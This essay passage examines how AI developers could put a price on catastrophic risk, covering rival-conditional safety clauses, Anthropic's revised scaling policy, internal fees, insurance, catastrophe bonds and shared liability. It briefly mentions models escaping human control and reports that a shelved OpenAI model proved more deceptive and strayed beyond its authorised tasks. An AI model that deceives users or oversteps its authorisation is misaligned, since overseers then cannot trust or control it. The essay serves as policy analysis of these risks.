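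For some risks the price should hardly fall. Williams and colleagues consider models that might escape human control. If each of two carelessly developed models has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the second raises the overall chance from 1% to 1.99%, so its price is only 1% lower than the first's. Harm from bad medical advice similarly grows with the number of users, whichever company's model gives the advice.

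A developer can also misjudge its rival. It has to estimate what the rival's model can do and how well protected it is, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it couldn't yet tell whether even one of its own models had crossed a threshold. Williams and colleagues add that attackers may not know which model is the least protected, or may get more from two models together than from either alone. OpenAI's clause has some protection against abuse, since the company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival, although the last condition is easy to meet if the rival is reckless.

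Meta's version is the most permissive if taken literally. Under it, a model reaches the critical threshold only if the disaster wouldn't happen without "this particular model". A second model just as dangerous as one already on sale would therefore have an internal price of zero.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

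Under its new policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. If it clearly leads the field with a highly capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all of its close rivals have strong safety measures, it will wait until it at least matches them. The price formula gives a high figure in these cases, because little risk exists without Anthropic's model. If some rivals are careless, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. When it relies heavily on rivals' risks to justify going ahead, its board and an independent trust must approve the risk report.

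### What a delayed release implies

Developers sometimes give up revenue for safety. Dividing the revenue they gave up by the risk they removed gives an implicit price. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had shelved the model because it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

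As a made-up example, suppose a developer with revenue of $17bn a quarter postpones a model by six weeks and loses 5% of its sales over that time. The delay costs it about $390m in revenue. If the delay removed a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths, the developer paid $390m per expected death avoided, 39 times the value US agencies usually assign to avoiding a death. If the chance was 1 in 10,000, the figure falls to $3.9m, less than half the agencies' value.

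Delaying a release gives only a lower limit on the price a developer puts on harm, since it might have been willing to lose more, while going ahead gives an upper limit. A developer that accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths for $5bn is valuing each expected death at no more than $50m. If a developer published the estimated risk and the money at stake for several decisions, outsiders could work out the range its price must lie in and notice if the decisions contradicted each other.

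Neither figure is available for GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI may not know them. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so many customers may have waited, in which case most of the revenue was postponed rather than lost. Forgone profit would be a better measure than forgone revenue, because a model that nobody uses has no running costs. The risk removed is the difference between two guesses. A developer also has a legal reason not to write it down. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that has acknowledged a risk will find it hard to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable.

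Even with both figures, the implicit price could overstate how much OpenAI cares about the public. A model that deceives its users and goes beyond its instructions is a bad product, so a company that cared only about profit might have shelved it too.

OpenAI's best-known spending promise also did not put a price on harm. In July 2023, the company pledged in *Introducing Superalignment* to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, on the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Both leaders of the team working on this problem left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Citing people familiar with the team, Jeremy Kahn then reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that it had never received the promised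 share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

Even as written, OpenAI's pledge was weaker than it sounded, because it covered a share of only the computing power the company had in 2023. If the company's total had tripled every year, the promised amount would have been about 2% of it after two years. The pledge also wasn't tied to risk, so it didn't grow as models became more dangerous, as the money raised by a fee on each model would have.

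### Who could impose a price

A developer's leaders could adopt an internal price more easily than the managers of most large companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its seven founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Whether or not they can, outside shareholders couldn't block an internal price, and a hostile bidder couldn't buy enough votes to remove it.

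Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company that must by law balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This answers much of Milton Friedman's objection that managers have no mandate to spend owners' money on other people, because investors can read these terms before buying shares.

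The founders' special share carries votes but no right to profits. In the voting formula of Broccardo and colleagues, an owner is held back by her share of the cost, not her share of the votes. A founder who holds 2% of the company's value and weighs other people's losses a tenth as heavily as her own would want a price of about 85% of the full damage. But the formula assumes that she would be as willing to give up a billion dollars as a hundred dollars, which seems doubtful.

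Many employees would probably support a price. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher quit in September, warning that developers were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. A company that depends on such people has a commercial reason to take their worries seriously.

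If the fee were collected in actual money, it could pay for safety work, as Microsoft's carbon fee pays for clean power. At the illustrative charges in the previous section, a developer would owe $100m for a model that it uses internally for a year and then releases. Four such models would raise $400m, about 0.6% of a year's revenue at Anthropic's latest quarterly rate. But if the true risks were a hundred times higher, charging for them at the same rate would bring the total to $40bn, well over half of revenue, so the developer can afford the fee only as long as it believes that its models are fairly safe.

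### Why developers probably won't

A developer that slows down can't assume the risk will fall much, because rivals may build the same thing. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, gave this as his reason for speeding up: "it's happening whether I do it or not" (quoted in Ben Gil Friedman, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, 2025). Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps build better AI.

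Developers have also made large financial commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0bn in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed $895.4bn to computing power, about 13 years of revenue at the current rate. A company with commitments that large depends on rapid growth, and every month's delay makes that growth harder to achieve.

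The threat of having to pay for a catastrophe gives a developer too little reason to be careful. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131bn, about 1.3% of the $10 trillion cost of a million deaths valued at $10m each. If a release adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of that loss, the full price is $1bn, but the company's expected loss of cash is only $13m. Even if shareholders would also lose $1 trillion of market value, their expected loss would be about $113m. A developer would charge itself more than that only out of concern for other people.

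A developer would also decide how much to charge itself. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for it. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. They publish their disagreements but don't set the rating.

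The ratings matter because they can change quickly. Webull reports that in August 2026 Anthropic called the overall risk from automated research low and said its models hadn't reached the threshold. It was less confident of this than before, because its models were doing so well on the most concrete tests that the scores no longer showed much improvement. In November METR said the August report had understated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a separate METR study, estimates that on well-specified tasks the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed.

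This doesn't prove that Anthropic deliberately lowered its August rating, since the evidence and the models changed in the meantime. Anthropic also gave METR the internal data it needed to find the problem. But no money depended directly on the rating. If a low rating had saved a division $1bn, its managers would have had a strong reason to defend it.

### Asking for a law instead

Several developers' leaders have asked governments to regulate the whole industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google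 DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk had backed his earlier call for a slowdown, in September.

None of these measures is a price, but a law could solve the problem in the two-developer table, where each developer drops its safeguard because the other has. If the law required both to keep their safeguards, they would together spend $30m and avoid $50m of expected harm. A waiting period also costs each company less when its rivals have to wait too, because customers can't switch to a rival's newer model.

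Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because large developers can afford compulsory assessments more easily than small developers can. But blocking training runs and delaying the next model would mainly hurt the leading companies, including Anthropic. That makes the proposal more credible than the oil companies' support for a carbon tax that never came close to passing.

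The filing is weaker evidence that Anthropic would charge itself. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that the company will accept evaluators on its premises whatever its rivals do, but that it thinks the other measures must apply to everyone. The evaluators could still help Anthropic set an internal price, since they could estimate the probability of harm independently of the managers who would pay the charge.

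### Insurance

An insurer could set the charge for a developer's catastrophic risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes compulsory catastrophe cover from a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. The law would bar developers from using a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because the developer would then be assessing its own risk again. Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he may be inclined to expect a lot from insurance.

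The premium alone would give a developer little incentive to reduce the risk. With the $30bn of cover in the earlier example, a developer that cut its yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the public's expected loss by $1bn a year but save only about $3m in premiums.

The insurer could do much more by setting conditions. It could inspect a developer's security, require particular safeguards and refuse cover to a developer that didn't comply. If the law made cover compulsory, a developer without it couldn't operate, so developers would probably comply. With only one insurer, they couldn't shop around for the most lenient one. But if that insurer were a mutual, the developers would own it and might agree to go easy on one another.

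### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that investors set the price of catastrophic AI risk. They would put money into a fund and receive high interest from the developer. If a specified disaster happened, they would lose some or all of their money, and the fund would pay for the damage. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge set by an independent index of its safety practices.

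The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand four to six times that amount on top for taking an unfamiliar risk. The developer's yearly payment would then be

$$2\%+(4\text{ to }6)\times 2\%=10\%\text{ to }14\%$$

of the fund. If five developers paid $10m each, they could support a fund of roughly $350m to $500m. The article expects the market might grow to between $3bn and $5bn within years.

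To sell the bonds, a developer would have to publish measures of its risk and let outsiders audit its safety practices. These would be real changes, and they would matter more than the surcharge. If a good score halved a $10m annual payment, the developer would save $5m a year, compared with the $20m that two weeks of extra testing cost in the earlier example.

The bonds also wouldn't reveal the price of the worst outcomes. An expected loss of 2% a year mostly reflects disasters much smaller than mass death, and investors, like insurers, have no reason to charge extra for human extinction. AI Frontiers suggests that if investors won't buy at plausible prices, the risk may be higher than developers assume, but investors might also stay away because a disaster would cut the value of their AI shares at the same time.

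### Shared liability

Ben Gil Friedman proposes a law under which, if an AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other developers would pay the rest. A court would set the total after the event, and a formula in the law would divide it according to how risky each developer was. He models this on the funds that US states use to pay the customers of failed insurers.

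Shared liability would make the industry pay for more of the harm, but still only a small part of it. Five developers with $130bn each could together pay $650bn, or 6.5% of a $10 trillion loss. Friedman would normally make the responsible developer spend everything it had before the others paid, so that no developer could be careless and leave its rivals to pay. He would allow exceptions, such as for a company close to a major safety breakthrough.

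Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from a developer's computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. As with a charge on computing power, a developer could lower its share by reducing any of these, but not by making the same model safer. Adding the results of independent audits to the formula would help reward safety improvements.

Shared liability would mainly change how developers treat their rivals. Under the clauses that developers use today, a careless rival gives them a reason to relax. With shared liability, a developer that could lose $130bn because of a rival's disaster would reduce its expected loss by $13m if it cut the chance of that disaster by 1 in 10,000. It would therefore have a reason to inspect the rival's safeguards and to give away safety tools that it now has little incentive to share.
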